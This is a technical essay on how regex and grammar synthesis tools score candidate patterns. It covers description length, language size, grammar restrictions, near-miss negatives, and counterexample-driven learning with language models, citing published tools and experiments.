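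Two examples with random digits agree at a given position one time in ten. They would differ at all ten digits outside the branch number only about 35% of the time, so it was somewhat lucky that Regex+ kept no other literal digits. A third example makes such coincidences much rarer, but it doesn't help with the branch number if it is another head office. Barbone and Pertseva use five CNPJs in the follow-up, all containing 0001, and again call the same output correct. With five examples, the literals add 23 to the score and four digit classes would add 56, so more examples of the same kind have widened the margin in favor of the wrong answer.

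The score is working as designed. If CNPJs were drawn at random from a language that allows any branch number, five in a row with 0001 would be very unlikely. But the user's examples aren't random draws from all CNPJs.

### Does the encoding decide the winner?

The most common objection to description length is that it depends on an arbitrary code. A designer who had already seen the examples could give the memorized list a one-bit codeword, and the list would always score best. Grünwald replies that the principle doesn't allow just any code, and that for some statistical models the refined version of the theory prescribes a specific one. He concedes that some arbitrariness remains for an infinite collection of hypotheses, such as all regular expressions. The simple two-part version used by XTRACT and Regex+ is the most affected by this arbitrariness.

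Multiplying the encoded length of every pattern in the email example by the same factor shows how much the choice of code matters. The desired pattern gives the shortest total description for any factor between about 0.64 and 2.57. Below that range the chain of names gives the shortest, and above it the overgeneral pattern does. The result doesn't depend on fine details of the code, but tripling the pattern lengths would lead to choosing the overgeneral pattern.

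The choice of code matters less as the number of examples grows. Changing the code for patterns changes a given pattern's length by a fixed number of bits, whereas the extra bits needed to encode the data under an overgeneral pattern increase with every example. A pattern that lists the examples also grows as new ones are added, and under any reasonable code it soon becomes longer than a fixed rule. With enough varied examples, different codes should therefore lead to the same pattern, but a tool that works from two or three examples can't rely on this.

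What counts toward the description length also matters. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) shows this with small neural networks that predicted the next symbol in strings from six formal languages, such as a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Abudy and colleagues started with networks that already solved each task perfectly, then used an evolutionary search to modify them. The search minimized prediction loss plus a complexity penalty.

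Two of the penalties, L1 and L2, are standard in machine learning and increase with the size of the network's numerical weights. A third increased with the number of bits needed to write the network down. A small number can still take many bits. For example, 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes more bits to write as a fraction. With L1 and L2, the search drifted away from the perfect networks, and prediction loss on test strings rose to as much as 16% above the optimum for L1 and 21% for L2. With description length, the loss stayed within about 2% of the optimum.

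The experiment tests whether a search keeps a correct solution under a given score, which is easier than finding one. Even so, the search didn't always keep it when the score was description length. For strings of correctly nested round and square brackets, it replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with an imperfect one of 327. Encoding the training strings took only 9 more bits, so the total description length fell. A slightly wrong rule can have a shorter total description than the correct one if its mistakes seldom show up in the examples.

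### Very few examples

Neither XTRACT nor Regex+ is likely to find the intended pattern from a single example, but they fail in different ways. XTRACT's simple encoding scheme gives letters and operators the same length, so the shortest encoding of the single string ab is the literal ab, and XTRACT returns the example itself.

Regex+ penalizes literals heavily. For epertsev@ucsd.edu alone, the overgeneral pattern has the best (lowest) score at 80.1, compared with 85.0 for the desired pattern and 98.8 for copying the address. Adding jrudek@ucsd.edu raises the desired pattern's score to 108.0 and the overgeneral pattern's to 132.7, so the desired pattern now scores better of the two. With one example, the prior largely determines whether the tool errs by copying the example or by accepting too much.

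Grünwald defends choosing simple hypotheses on small samples as a strategy for predicting well, not as a claim that the world is simple. The reasoning is close to that behind the Occam bound, and it does little to help someone who needs the exact format of an email address. A tool could instead show the user several patterns with similar scores. Regex+ lists its top five, which helps a person but not an automatic checker that must use a single pattern.

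### Repeated examples

Repeating the same strings favors the memorized list. In XTRACT's bit encoding, the list of ab, abab and ababab takes 42 bits to write, plus 2 bits for each string it encodes. `(ab)*` takes only 15 bits to write, but it needs 3 bits for ab and 5 for each of the other two. With three copies of each string, the total is 54 bits for `(ab)*` and 60 for the list. With four copies, the list becomes shorter, at 66 bits compared with 67. Garofalakis and colleagues removed duplicates, which prevents this.

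But repetition can also be good evidence for a list. For example, the weekday abbreviations match both a list of the seven and the general pattern `[A-Z][a-z]{2}`, which accepts any capital letter followed by two lowercase ones. With 95 possible characters, each character of a pattern takes 6.57 bits, so the list takes 177 bits and the general pattern 85. Specifying each example then takes 2.8 bits with the list and 14.1 with the general pattern, which accepts 17,576 strings.

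If each of the seven names appears once, encoding them takes 184 bits with the general pattern and 197 with the list. From nine examples on, the list takes fewer bits. This is the right result, because we would not expect the same seven names to keep recurring if any such three-letter string were allowed. Removing duplicates would discard this evidence, and the general pattern would always take fewer bits.

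Whether to remove repeated examples depends on how they were collected. If someone takes the weekday from each of a thousand unrelated emails, the repeats are informative. If a server log contains the same address a thousand times because one visitor kept reloading a page, the repeats provide almost no evidence about which addresses are valid.

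## Scoring how much a pattern accepts, and restricting the grammar

XTRACT and Regex+ encode each example by following the structure of a pattern, so two patterns that accept the same strings can give the examples different code lengths. A generality score avoids this by counting the strings a pattern accepts.

### Counting strings with an automaton

A program can count the strings a pattern accepts without listing them. It converts the pattern to a deterministic automaton, in which each string follows exactly one path, and computes how many strings of each length lead to each state. For `1.*0.*` over binary strings, the two states that matter are P, reached by strings of only 1s, and Q, the accepting state, reached by strings that start with 1 and contain a 0. Adding a 0 moves a string from P to Q, and adding either character to a string in Q keeps it there. Each length therefore has one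 string in P, and the number in Q is one more than twice the number for the previous length.

| Length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings in P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strings in Q (accepted) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Counting time grows only in proportion to string length, but converting the pattern to a deterministic automaton can greatly increase the number of states. The pattern `[01]*1[01]{9}` requires the tenth character from the end to be 1. A nondeterministic automaton for it has 11 states, while the smallest deterministic one has 1,024. Counting paths in a nondeterministic automaton can give the wrong total, because a string with several accepting paths is counted several times.

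Taking the base-2 logarithm turns the count into bits per example. `[a-z]{3}` accepts 17,576 strings and takes 14.1 bits, the same as the general weekday pattern. `[0-9]{3}` and `\d\d\d` each accept 1,000 strings and take 10 bits. For the examples 407 and 212, `[a-z0-9]{3}` also fits, but it accepts 46,656 strings and takes 15.5 bits per example, so the digit patterns score better.

### Infinite languages

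A pattern that accepts infinitely many strings has no finite count to take the logarithm of. One solution is to count only strings up to some maximum length, but the examples don't determine that maximum, and the choice can change which pattern wins. The pattern `\d+` also fits 407 and 212. Up to length four it accepts 11,110 strings, fewer than the 46,656 of `[a-z0-9]{3}`. Up to length five it accepts 111,110, which is more.

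The alternative is to assign a probability to each length and treat all accepted strings of that length as equally likely. Suppose lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A three-digit example then takes 13 bits under `\d+` (3 for the length and 10 for the digits), compared with 15.5 under `[a-z0-9]{3}`, which needs no bits for the length. But if all lengths from 1 to 50 are equally likely, `\d+` takes 15.6 bits, slightly more than `[a-z0-9]{3}`. A length distribution replaces the sharp limit with a gradual one, but the designer still has to choose the distribution.

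### Data cost, one length at a time

In the article that contains the prefix-tree construction, Bex and colleagues use a data cost from *The Power and Perils of MDL*, by Adriaans and Vitányi. It applies the formula from the previous section, log₂ C(m, d), separately to each length. For a pattern r and a set of examples S, the data cost is the sum over lengths i, up to a limit n, of

2 log₂ i + log₂ C(Lᵢ, Sᵢ),

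where Lᵢ is the number of strings of length i that r accepts and Sᵢ is the number of examples of that length. The first term is an allowance for stating the length, and the second is the cost of picking out the examples. (At length zero the logarithm is undefined, so the sum has to start at one.)

Dong, Li and Chen (2019), in *Learning Restricted Regular Expressions with Interleaving*, use patterns with an interleaving sign, `&`, which shuffles two strings together while keeping each one's order, so `a&bc` accepts abc, bac and bca. They ran three learning tools on the strings aabcde, acdcfe, dbbcfe and adbcef, with a limit of 13.

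| Pattern | Strings of length 6 | Strings up to length 13 | Data cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a*&b*&c+&d&e&f?` | 4,230 | 171 million | 108.7 |
| `(a*de)&(b*c+f?)` | 256 | 179,000 | 92.5 |
| `a*(b*c+&d)(e&f?)` | 80 | 4,862 | 85.7 |

The length terms add 65.1 bits to every row, so they don't affect the ranking. The rest of each total comes from length six, because all four examples have six characters. For the last pattern, that remainder is log₂ C(80, 4) = 20.6 bits.

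Language size and data cost agree here, but they can rank patterns differently. Language size counts strings up to length 13, most of which are long, while data cost ignores every length at which there are no examples. If all the examples have three digits, `\d{3}` and `\d+` have the same data cost for any shared limit, so the shorter pattern, `\d+`, has the lower total description length, whereas language size strongly favours `\d{3}`.

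### How iDRegEx chooses a pattern

Bex and colleagues compared the two measures in iDRegEx, a tool that learns the patterns in XML schemas from positive examples alone. Each symbol in these patterns is a whole element name. iDRegEx restricts the patterns to *k-occurrence expressions*, in which no symbol appears more than k times. For example, `a+b+` is 1-occurrence and `aa?b+` is 2-occurrence.

For each k from 1 to 4, iDRegEx makes ten attempts to build a pattern:

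1. It creates an automaton with k states for every symbol and connections between all of them.
2. It adjusts the probabilities of the connections to make the examples as likely as possible.
3. Where a state has several connections that read the same symbol, it keeps the most probable one. It then removes connections that no example uses.
4. It converts the automaton to a pattern and discards the result if it isn't deterministic.

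This produces at most 40 candidates, all of which accept every example, and the one with the best score is chosen. The best candidate by *language size* accepts the fewest strings of up to 2m + 1 symbols, where m is the number of symbols written in the pattern, not counting operators. The best by description length has the smallest sum of written length and data cost, with the same limit on string length.

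For the target `(bcda|a|b|e)+`, m is 7 and the length limit is 15, and the target accepts about 24.7 million strings within that limit. XTRACT returned `(a|b|c|d|e)*`, which accepts 61 million strings even though its limit is only 11, so language size ranks the target first.

Bex and colleagues tested iDRegEx on 100 artificial targets, counting only an exactly equivalent pattern as a success. Given 300 examples for each of the 45 targets with five symbols, iDRegEx recovered 98% of them when it chose patterns by language size and 21% when it chose by description length.

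#### Why description length did so badly

An earlier version of iDRegEx, which Bex and colleagues published in 2008, also chose by description length and recovered 39 of 45 targets with five symbols, or 86%. The 21% therefore doesn't show that description length performs poorly in general. The table compares the 2008 version with the 2010 version that chose by language size. *Coverage* is the share of connections in the target's automaton that at least one example uses.

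| Test | 2008, description length | 2010, language size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 symbols, full coverage | 86% | 98% |
| 10 symbols, full coverage | 93% | 75% |
| 15 symbols, full coverage | 70% | 50% |
| 5 symbols, 90% coverage | 25% | 75% |
| 10 symbols, 90% coverage | 64% | 20% |
| 49 real schema patterns | 100% | 73% |

The versions also differ in how they convert automata to patterns, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the score. It still shows that description length can work well in this kind of tool.

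One possible cause of the poor result in 2010 is that the limit of 2m + 1 varies between candidates. Suppose the target is `aa?b+` and a broader candidate is `a+b+`. For `a+b+`, m is 2, so the sum stops at length five and the length terms total 13.8 bits. For the target, m is 3, so the sum stops at length seven and the length terms total 24.6 bits. Picking out the examples adds at most 5.2 bits for the broader pattern, so any examples drawn from the target take fewer bits to encode with the broader pattern than with the target itself. The broader pattern is also shorter, so minimizing description length never selects the target.

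Language size has the same flaw, though the margin is smaller. It counts 10 strings for `a+b+` and 11 for `aa?b+`, even though `a+b+` accepts every string that `aa?b+` does. With a shared limit of seven, the counts would be 21 and 11, and the narrower pattern would score better. The varying limit also makes the score depend on how a pattern is written. For example, `a+` has a language size of 3, while the equivalent `aa*` has 5.

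The 2008 version based its limit on k and the number of symbols. If each candidate used its own k, the limit would have varied between candidates there too, so this flaw may not explain the whole difference.

#### Real schemas

The 49 real patterns came from the official schema for XML Schema files, and the examples came from files that people had written. When it chose by language size, iDRegEx recovered 73% of the patterns, and every wrong pattern it produced was narrower than the target. On the artificial targets with full coverage, the faster variant's wrong patterns were always broader than the target.

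This difference fits how the score works. People who write schemas rarely or never use some permitted combinations, and when the score counts accepted strings, a pattern scores better if it excludes whatever the examples happen to lack. All 49 targets were 1-occurrence expressions, so a stricter limit on k would have removed many of the overly narrow candidates.

### Why language size did not select a list

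When all patterns share a limit that covers every example, each passing pattern has a language size of at least the number of distinct examples. The memorized list has exactly that number, so choosing by language size alone picks out the list. iDRegEx avoided this partly because it compared only 40 candidates and partly because a small k excludes most lists.

A pattern without `*` or `+` can use each written symbol at most once per string. If there are s different symbols and each appears at most k times in the pattern, such a pattern can't accept a string longer than k × s symbols. With five different symbols and k = 4, a single example 21 symbols long rules out every pattern with a finite language.

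The right value of k depends on the rule, as the seven binary positives show:

- With k = 1, the narrowest pattern that fits is `(10*)+`, which accepts every string that starts with 1. The rule needs two copies of each digit and is unavailable.
- With k = 2, the rule `10(0|1)*` is available and no list is, because 1000 contains three 0s.
- With k = 3, the compact list `10((0|1)(0|1)?)?` becomes available. It has a language size of 7, compared with 255 for the rule.

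iDRegEx allows k up to 4, so its grammar would not exclude the list in this case. The limit works much better for XML because schemas have many element names and rarely repeat them. In a survey of 819 schemas that Bex and colleagues cite, symbols occurred only a few times per pattern, and usually just once.

#### Learning from positive strings

Gold's theorem doesn't apply to k-occurrence expressions because, for a fixed k, they can't describe every finite language. Bex and colleagues prove that the deterministic ones are learnable from positive strings. After removing redundant parts, any k-occurrence expression over s symbols has at most 10ks characters, so there are only finitely many. As in Gold's result for labelled strings, the learner picks the first pattern in a fixed order that fits the examples. Here, the order puts each pattern before any whose language strictly contains its own.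 Every pattern ahead of the target therefore rejects some string in the target's language, so positive strings are enough to rule it out.

A learner can need a very large number of examples to identify the right pattern. Bex and colleagues consider a target with n symbols, `(a₁a₂|a₃|…|aₙ)+`, and a learner that must handle patterns with up to 2n + 3 copies of each symbol. For each string of up to n symbols that avoids a₁ and a₂, some other pattern in the class accepts everything in the target's language except that string. The learner therefore needs all of these strings as examples, which means more than two million for n = 8.

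iDRegEx recovered the same target from 500. It doesn't have the theoretical guarantee, but it also never considers most of the near-identical patterns that make the guarantee so demanding.

### What other restrictions cost

A limit on k that suits XML would exclude many text formats. Written without repetition counts or character classes, the date rule `\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}` contains eight copies of each digit. But a limit of eight also allows the list `2026-12-05|2026-12-06`, whose most frequent character, 2, appears six times. Treating `\d` as one symbol and `{4}` as an operator would help, because the rule then contains three copies of `\d`.

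A cap on written length has a similar problem. For multiples of three, any cap that allows the 107-character rule also allows Norvig's 44-character accidental pattern.

Banning free use of "or" is a stronger restriction. Dong and colleagues allow each symbol only once and provide sequences, interleaving and repetition, but no alternatives. They collected 137,286 expressions from Relax NG schemas, and their class covered a larger share of these than any of the four other restricted classes they compared. However, it cannot express some simple rules. Its nearest pattern to "either a or b" is `a?b?`, which also accepts ab and the empty string. For the weekdays, a chain of seven optional names accepts 128 strings instead of seven.

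A pattern can also list the test strings by making each one optional. A general pattern for user names of one to eight lowercase letters accepts 217 billion strings. The chain of optional names from the Regex+ example accepts fewer than that with up to 37 names, so it counts as narrower by language size. A designer could ban optional groups of several letters, but then a pattern couldn't include an optional "www." or "Dr." either.

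Interleaving also makes the score harder to calculate. An automaton that accepts n symbols in any order needs 2ⁿ states to track which ones have already appeared. Dong and colleagues found that counting took too long for large sets of symbols, so they added a measure that ignores repetition and counts only the possible orders. On astronomical records from NASA, a tool that joined all ten symbols by interleaving allowed 10!, or about 3.6 million, orders, while the pattern from Dong and colleagues' method allowed two. This measure can only compare patterns with the same symbols and the same repetition signs on those symbols.

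### Larger grammars leave more wrong answers

Restricting the grammar is useful outside regex synthesis too. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) studied programs that search for *loop invariants*, statements about a program's variables that stay true each time a loop repeats. They ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems with six grammars, from one that could only compare values for equality to one with general integer arithmetic.

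Every tool failed with larger grammars on some problems it had solved with smaller ones. For instance, adding multiplication by a constant made CVC4 fail on 21 such problems.

A larger grammar takes longer to search, which could explain the failures without any overfitting. To separate these causes, Padhi and colleagues counted the rounds that one tool, LoopInvGen, took to reach its answers. In each round, the tool proposes an expression that fits the examples so far, and a checker either proves it correct or returns a counterexample, which becomes a new example. More rounds therefore mean more wrong expressions that fitted the examples. When a larger grammar slowed the tool down, the number of rounds rose in 27% of cases and stayed the same in 67%. Search time was the more common problem, but overfitting was also substantial.

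On one problem, LoopInvGen needed 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds with a grammar of simple inequalities, and 88 rounds and 68 seconds with the largest grammar. With a medium-sized grammar, it took 57 rounds to find exactly the same invariant as with the largest.

Padhi and colleagues define the *potential for overfitting* as the number of expressions in the grammar that fit the examples but are wrong. Enlarging a grammar can't reduce this number, because the larger grammar still contains all the wrong expressions from the smaller one. They also prove that if a grammar is expressive enough, then for any learner and any number m, some solvable problem requires more than m examples.

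Their remedy is to run the same tool with several grammars in parallel and take the first solution. This made all five tools more reliable, and failures then tended to decrease as the grammars grew. Taking the first solution is safe for loop invariants because the checker proves each answer correct. A regex checker that only tests a fixed set of strings can't do that. Given only the seven binary positives, a run limited to one copy of each digit could return `(10*)+` and end the search before another run found the rule.

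### A probabilistic grammar for each pattern

Ouyang keeps a fairly broad grammar, with characters, character classes, "or" and `*`, and uses a Bayesian score to choose among the patterns. In the prior, each literal character multiplies a pattern's probability by 0.0002, and each character class by 0.002. These factors correspond to description lengths of 12.3 bits for a literal and 9.0 bits for a class, so the prior is a length penalty that is smaller for classes than for literals.

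For the likelihood, Ouyang treats a pattern as a set of rules for writing strings one character at a time, with all the options at each step equally likely. Consider the string abababab:

- Under `(ab)+`, the only choice is whether to stop or continue after each b. The string contains four b's, so its probability is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or 4 bits.
- Under `(a|b)+`, there are four options at every character: a or b, followed by stopping or continuing. The probability is (1/4)⁸ = 1/65,536, or 16 bits.

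The chance of stopping gives a distribution over string lengths, so the score needs no maximum length. But two sets of rules for the same language can give the same string different probabilities, so the likelihood depends on the rules as well as the language.

Ouyang tested the method on examples that online workers had written to teach four simple rules, such as "ends in s" and "is enclosed in square brackets". Each rule had about 30 sets of one to thirteen examples. Other people tried to infer the rules from these sets and succeeded 48% of the time. The correct pattern was among the algorithm's ten most probable answers for 92% of the sets where most people had succeeded, and still for 80% of those where most had failed.

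The comparison favours the algorithm because a top-ten list gives it ten chances. People also considered more kinds of hypotheses, such as "the string names a mammal", while the algorithm searched only regular expressions. The results suggest that the score is useful with small sets of examples, but they don't show that the algorithm infers rules better than people do.

On two of the example sets, people and the algorithm had opposite results. One set for "ends in s" contained eight long strings, and its negatives were not close variants of its positives. Nobody found the rule, but the algorithm gave it a probability close to 1. In a set for the square-bracket rule, the teacher had made the negatives by changing a positive string just enough to break the rule. Of the people who saw this set, 90% found the rule, but the algorithm ranked the rule 31st, with a probability of 0.001. It ranked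 `.hello]` higher, which accepts any character followed by "hello]".

The algorithm did badly because it uses negative strings only to eliminate patterns. A person also asks why the teacher chose those negatives, and notices that each one changes a feature that matters. Ouyang's likelihood has no term for that choice, so a carefully chosen negative has no more effect than any other string that eliminates the same patterns.

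## Whether better test strings make penalties unnecessary

A memorized list and an overgeneral pattern both pass because the tests include no string that they get wrong. A designer could therefore add such strings instead of scoring simplicity. The strings needed to catch a list are different from those needed to catch an overgeneral pattern.

### Held-out positives and near-miss negatives

Held-out strings are labelled strings that the checker uses for scoring but never shows to the solver. A regex that only lists the positives it was shown will fail on held-out positives. For example, the string `10000` is enough to rule out a list of the seven binary positives. Held-out positives can't rule out `.*`, because it accepts all of them.

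Negative test strings can rule out `.*`, which accepts them, but not a pattern that only lists the positive test strings, which rejects them all. They also can't rule out a more compact pattern such as `2026-12-\d\d`, because every string it accepts is in the date format. Either a positive or a negative string can rule out `202.*`, since it rejects 1999-07-31 and accepts 202x.

Testing on held-out strings can expose patterns that fit their examples but generalize poorly. *Neuro-Symbolic Regex Synthesis Framework via Neural Example Splitting* (2022) included Blue-Fringe among the tools it tested. This 1998 algorithm builds an automaton from the examples and merges its states. It fitted the examples for every test regex in three real-world collections. On unseen strings, half positive and half negative, its patterns were right only 52 to 54% of the time because they rejected nearly all the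 positives.

AlphaRegex, which searches for simple patterns, found a passing pattern for only 14% of the RegExLib regexes within its three-second limit. But 85% of those patterns classified every unseen string correctly, compared with 0.1% for Blue-Fringe. The comparison favors AlphaRegex, since the regexes it could solve in three seconds were probably the simpler ones.

Negative strings have to be chosen more carefully than positive ones. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Regex Synthesis with Complex Structures*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out that random negatives tend to be obviously wrong. They instead made near misses by changing one part of the correct pattern so that it accepted only strings the original rejects, then drawing a string from the changed pattern. For the date rule, changing `\d{4}` to `\d{5}` could produce 20261-12-05.

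One near miss can settle an ambiguity. A worker described a pattern as a sequence that starts with a letter followed by two numbers. This could mean exactly three characters, or any string that begins that way. The negative string a123 rules out the second reading.

### How many negatives are enough

Suppose a pattern wrongly accepts a share q of the negative strings that a designer might draw. Each independent draw fails to expose it with probability 1 − q, so it passes k negatives with probability

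(1 − q)^k.

To keep this below 5%, the designer needs k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q), which is about 3/q when q is small.

| Share wrongly accepted (q) | Negatives needed for a 95% chance of catching the pattern |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ye and colleagues supply six negatives per pattern, about as many as Stack Overflow users give. If those were drawn at random, a pattern that wrongly accepts 10% of negatives (q = 10%) would still reject all six 53% of the time.

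The value of q depends on how the designer makes the negatives. Take the date rule `\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}` and the overgeneral pattern `[\d-]+`, which accepts any string of digits and hyphens:

- If the negatives are random strings of ten printable characters, almost none consist only of digits and hyphens. The designer would need about seven billion of them.
- If the designer takes a valid date and changes one character, there are 868 changes that break the rule. The overgeneral pattern accepts 28 of the results, so q is 3.2% and 92 negatives are enough.
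- If the designer only swaps in digits and hyphens, the overgeneral pattern accepts every negative, and a single one catches it.

The third method works so well because the designer had this particular mistake in mind. It would never catch a pattern that allows letters.

Sampling from a grammar can also miss errors. *How Good are Input Grammar Miners* (Bettscheider and Zeller, 2026) studied tools that infer a program's input format and found that the usual tests favour short inputs. For the small programming language Tiny-C, one inferred grammar had a precision (the share of the inputs it produces that are valid) of 75% when tested on single grammar elements, but only 46% when tested on chains of five. Inputs from the test on chains therefore expose an error 54% of the time, compared with 25% for single elements.

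#### Many candidates and wrong labels

The formula applies to one pattern chosen before the test. A solver that tries many patterns and keeps whichever passes is more likely to keep a wrong one that passed by chance. With 1,000 candidates that each have q = 10%, the designer needs 94 negatives instead of 29 for a less than 5% chance that any candidate passes.

This is the Occam bound again, with test strings and length limits partly able to replace each other. With 95 printable characters, allowing one more character multiplies the number of possible patterns by about 95, so at q = 10% the designer needs about 43 more negatives for the same guarantee. That may be a good trade if test strings are easy to generate, but a user who types them by hand would do better with the length limit.

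Adding strings also adds labelling errors. If a program makes negatives by changing one character of a date and doesn't check the results against the rule, some of them will be valid dates. Suppose 1% of the negatives are valid. The correct pattern accepts those, so the probability that it rejects all 299 negatives is 0.99^299, or about 5%. A wrong pattern that accepts 1% of the negatives (q = 1%) has the same chance, so if the checker requires a perfect score, the larger test set does not favour the correct pattern over the wrong one.

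### Counterexamples from the difference between two automata

If the intended pattern is known, a program can search for a counterexample to the synthesized one. It converts both patterns to deterministic automata and runs them side by side, tracking the pair of states they are in. Any string that leads to a pair in which only one state is accepting is a counterexample. If no such pair is reachable, the patterns match the same strings.

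Searching the pairs in order of string length gives the shortest counterexample. With `10[01]*` as the target, the shortest counterexample is the empty string for `.*`, 110 for `1.*0.*`, and 10000 for the memorized list. The program finds each fault directly, however small q is. *Neuro-Symbolic Regex Synthesis Framework via Neural Example Splitting* notes that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. It is manageable for small patterns, though.

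Counterexamples don't force a solver to generalize, though. Given the counterexample 10000, a solver can append `|10000` to its list. It can repeat this indefinitely because the intended language is infinite, and each new list fits every string so far.

Dana Angluin's L-Star algorithm (1987), the classic method for learning from counterexamples, has its own simplicity preference that keeps it from listing test strings indefinitely. It also queries individual strings, and it always proposes an automaton with as few states as its observations allow. A growing list needs more states, so L-Star stops proposing lists once a smaller automaton fits.

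#### Language models with counterexamples

Liu and colleagues used difference automata to teach language models, with target patterns from two sets. The *Simple* set contains randomly generated textbook expressions over the letters a, b and c. The *Extended* set adapts patterns from a 2013 collection and adds features such as counted repetition, intersection and negation. They grouped the targets by *star depth*, which is how deeply repetition signs are nested, so `(a*b)*` has depth 2.

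They compared three methods, mainly with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b:

- *Standard* gives the model random labelled strings, starting with three and increasing to as many as 3,000.
- *Single* starts with at most eight labelled strings. After each wrong answer it adds up to 250 counterexamples, for at most 12 rounds.
- *Agentic* also asks the model to explain what went wrong with its last answer, and allows up to three attempts per round to repair it.

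A run counts as a success only if the model finds a pattern equivalent to the target. The table shows the hardest group in each set.

| Method | Simple, depth 4 | Extended, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.2% | 38.9% |
| Single | 23.8% | 68.5% |
| Agentic | 38.1% | 74.1% |

On the Simple set, 3.2% is two successes in 63 runs, and 38.1% is 24 successes. All three methods included an instruction to prefer simple patterns, so that instruction can't explain the gains. Even with it and thousands of random strings, Standard failed on nearly all of the hardest Simple targets.

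The agentic method also had more chances to be right, up to 36 guesses instead of 12, because the program checked every repair attempt against the target. But extra candidates alone don't seem to help much. When Liu and colleagues had the model propose ten patterns at a time and kept the one that best fitted the examples, this did no better than Single.

Many characters often have the same effect on the difference automaton, so Liu and colleagues also merged strings that differ only in those characters into *clustered counterexamples*. For example, the program shows the model `S[0-9]#run`, which stands for ten strings with the same label, instead of listing S2#run, S8#run and so on. On Simple targets of depth 2, clustering raised the agentic success rate from 47.6% to 85.7%.

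The agentic method helped a stronger model less. At depth 3, it raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting from 75.0% with random strings to 85.7%, compared with an increase from 19.0% to 76.2% for gpt-oss-120b.

#### Removing the preference for simple patterns

Liu and colleagues also ran the agentic method without the instruction to prefer simple patterns. That run is the most direct test of whether good counterexamples make the instruction unnecessary.

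| Targets | With the preference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, depth 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Simple, depth 2 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Simple, depth 3 | 76.2% | 71.4% |
| Extended, depth 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Extended, depth 1 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Extended, depth 2 | 77.8% | 83.3% |

Each Simple group had 21 runs, so the drop from 76.2% to 71.4% is a difference of one run. The differences in the Extended set are also one run each, in opposite directions. The preference made no measurable difference to final success. However, a test this small could easily miss a moderate effect, and this one left out the hardest Simple group.

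The preference did affect the early rounds, when the model had only a few examples. Liu and colleagues observed that without it, the model was more likely to write long, overly specific patterns. Later counterexamples corrected this, because a highly specific pattern rarely fits a large and varied set of strings. A user who supplies six strings and answers no follow-up questions stays in the early stage, where the preference seemed to help.

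An extra instruction in the prompt also acted as a mild length penalty. It told the model to prefer simpler, more general patterns and to stay within 60 characters for Simple targets or 150 for Extended ones. The model got no reward for shortening a pattern that was already within the limit. The basic prompt also asked for a "concise regex", so the model was still told to be brief when the extra instruction was removed.

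### When nobody knows the intended pattern

A designer who generates artificial tasks knows the target expression and can compare its automaton with the candidate's instead of using test strings. This check rejects both a memorized list of strings and `.*`, so a length penalty doesn't make it more accurate. In most practical tasks, however, nobody has written the target down, because a user who already had the right pattern wouldn't need a tool to find it.

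A user may still be able to judge individual answers. *Multi-modal Synthesis of Regular Expressions* (2019) describes Regel, which works from an English description and examples. It found the intended pattern for 151 of 200 tasks. After each failure, the researchers simulated a helpful user by adding two examples that ruled out the wrong answer, and Regel eventually solved 185. But a real user would have to notice that the pattern was wrong and think of a string that shows it.

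Liu and colleagues note that the teacher doesn't need the target and could look for violations of known constraints or test cases. Its counterexamples would then reveal only the mistakes that those constraints or test cases cover.

#### Asking a program about new strings

Sometimes a program can label any string, even though nobody has a description of its rule. Software that reads files, for example, accepts valid input and prints an error message for the rest. *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars* (Bastani, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool called GLADE that uses such programs as oracles.

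GLADE begins with a pattern that accepts only a given valid input, which is a memorized list with one item. It then tries to generalize the pattern step by step. For each possible change, it generates a few strings that the new pattern would accept and the old one would not, and runs the program on them. It drops the change if the program rejects any of them. Starting from `<a>hi</a>`, some of the steps are:

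1. Repeat the whole string. The program accepts both the empty string and `<a>hi</a><a>hi</a>`, so GLADE keeps the change.
2. Repeat everything except the last `>`. The program rejects `<a>hi</a<a>hi</a>`, so GLADE drops the change.
3. Repeat only `hi`. The program accepts `<a></a>` and `<a>hihi</a>`.
4. Allow h and i separately. The program accepts `<a>h</a>` and `<a>i</a>`.

The result is `(<a>(h|i)*</a>)*`. Later steps extend h and i to all lowercase letters and allow tags inside tags, which goes beyond regular expressions. GLADE has no length penalty. It tries the more general changes first and relies on the program to reject those that are too general.

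Bastani and colleagues reported nearly perfect results on four input formats, with 50 starting strings for each. Besides precision, which is low for an overgeneral pattern, they measured *recall*, the share of valid strings that the learned grammar accepts. Recall is low for a memorized list.

Later studies found much lower recall. Kulkarni, Lemieux and Sen (2021), in *Learning Highly Recursive Input Grammars*, tested GLADE on formats including JSON, XML and a small programming language. On seven of them, its precision was at least 0.98, but its recall ranged from 0.01 to 0.42. The checks kept GLADE from accepting too much, but its grammars rejected most valid inputs.

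In *Synthesizing Input Grammars*, Bendrissou, Gopinath and Zeller (2022) rebuilt GLADE from its published description and got very large grammars that "essentially enumerated inputs". Their abstract adds that the original scores were too optimistic and in some cases based on the wrong language. So an oracle that can label any string doesn't guarantee that a tool will do more than list its examples. GLADE learns a separate pattern from each starting string and joins the patterns with "or", so any part of a string it fails to generalize stays in the grammar unchanged.

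Kulkarni and colleagues' tool, Arvada, also queries an oracle, but it searches for the smallest grammar that fits the examples. On the same seven formats, its average recall ranged from 0.52 to 1.00 and its precision was at least 0.90. This suggests that preferring small grammars helps even with an oracle, although the two tools differ in many other ways.

Arvada also shows the limits of checking a sample. Before merging two parts of a grammar, it replaces each with the other and tests at most 50 of the resulting strings in each direction. If 1% of all the resulting strings were invalid, 50 independent draws would include no invalid string about 60% of the time. On Tiny-C and JavaScript, the two most complex formats, Arvada's precision fell to 0.73 and 0.42.

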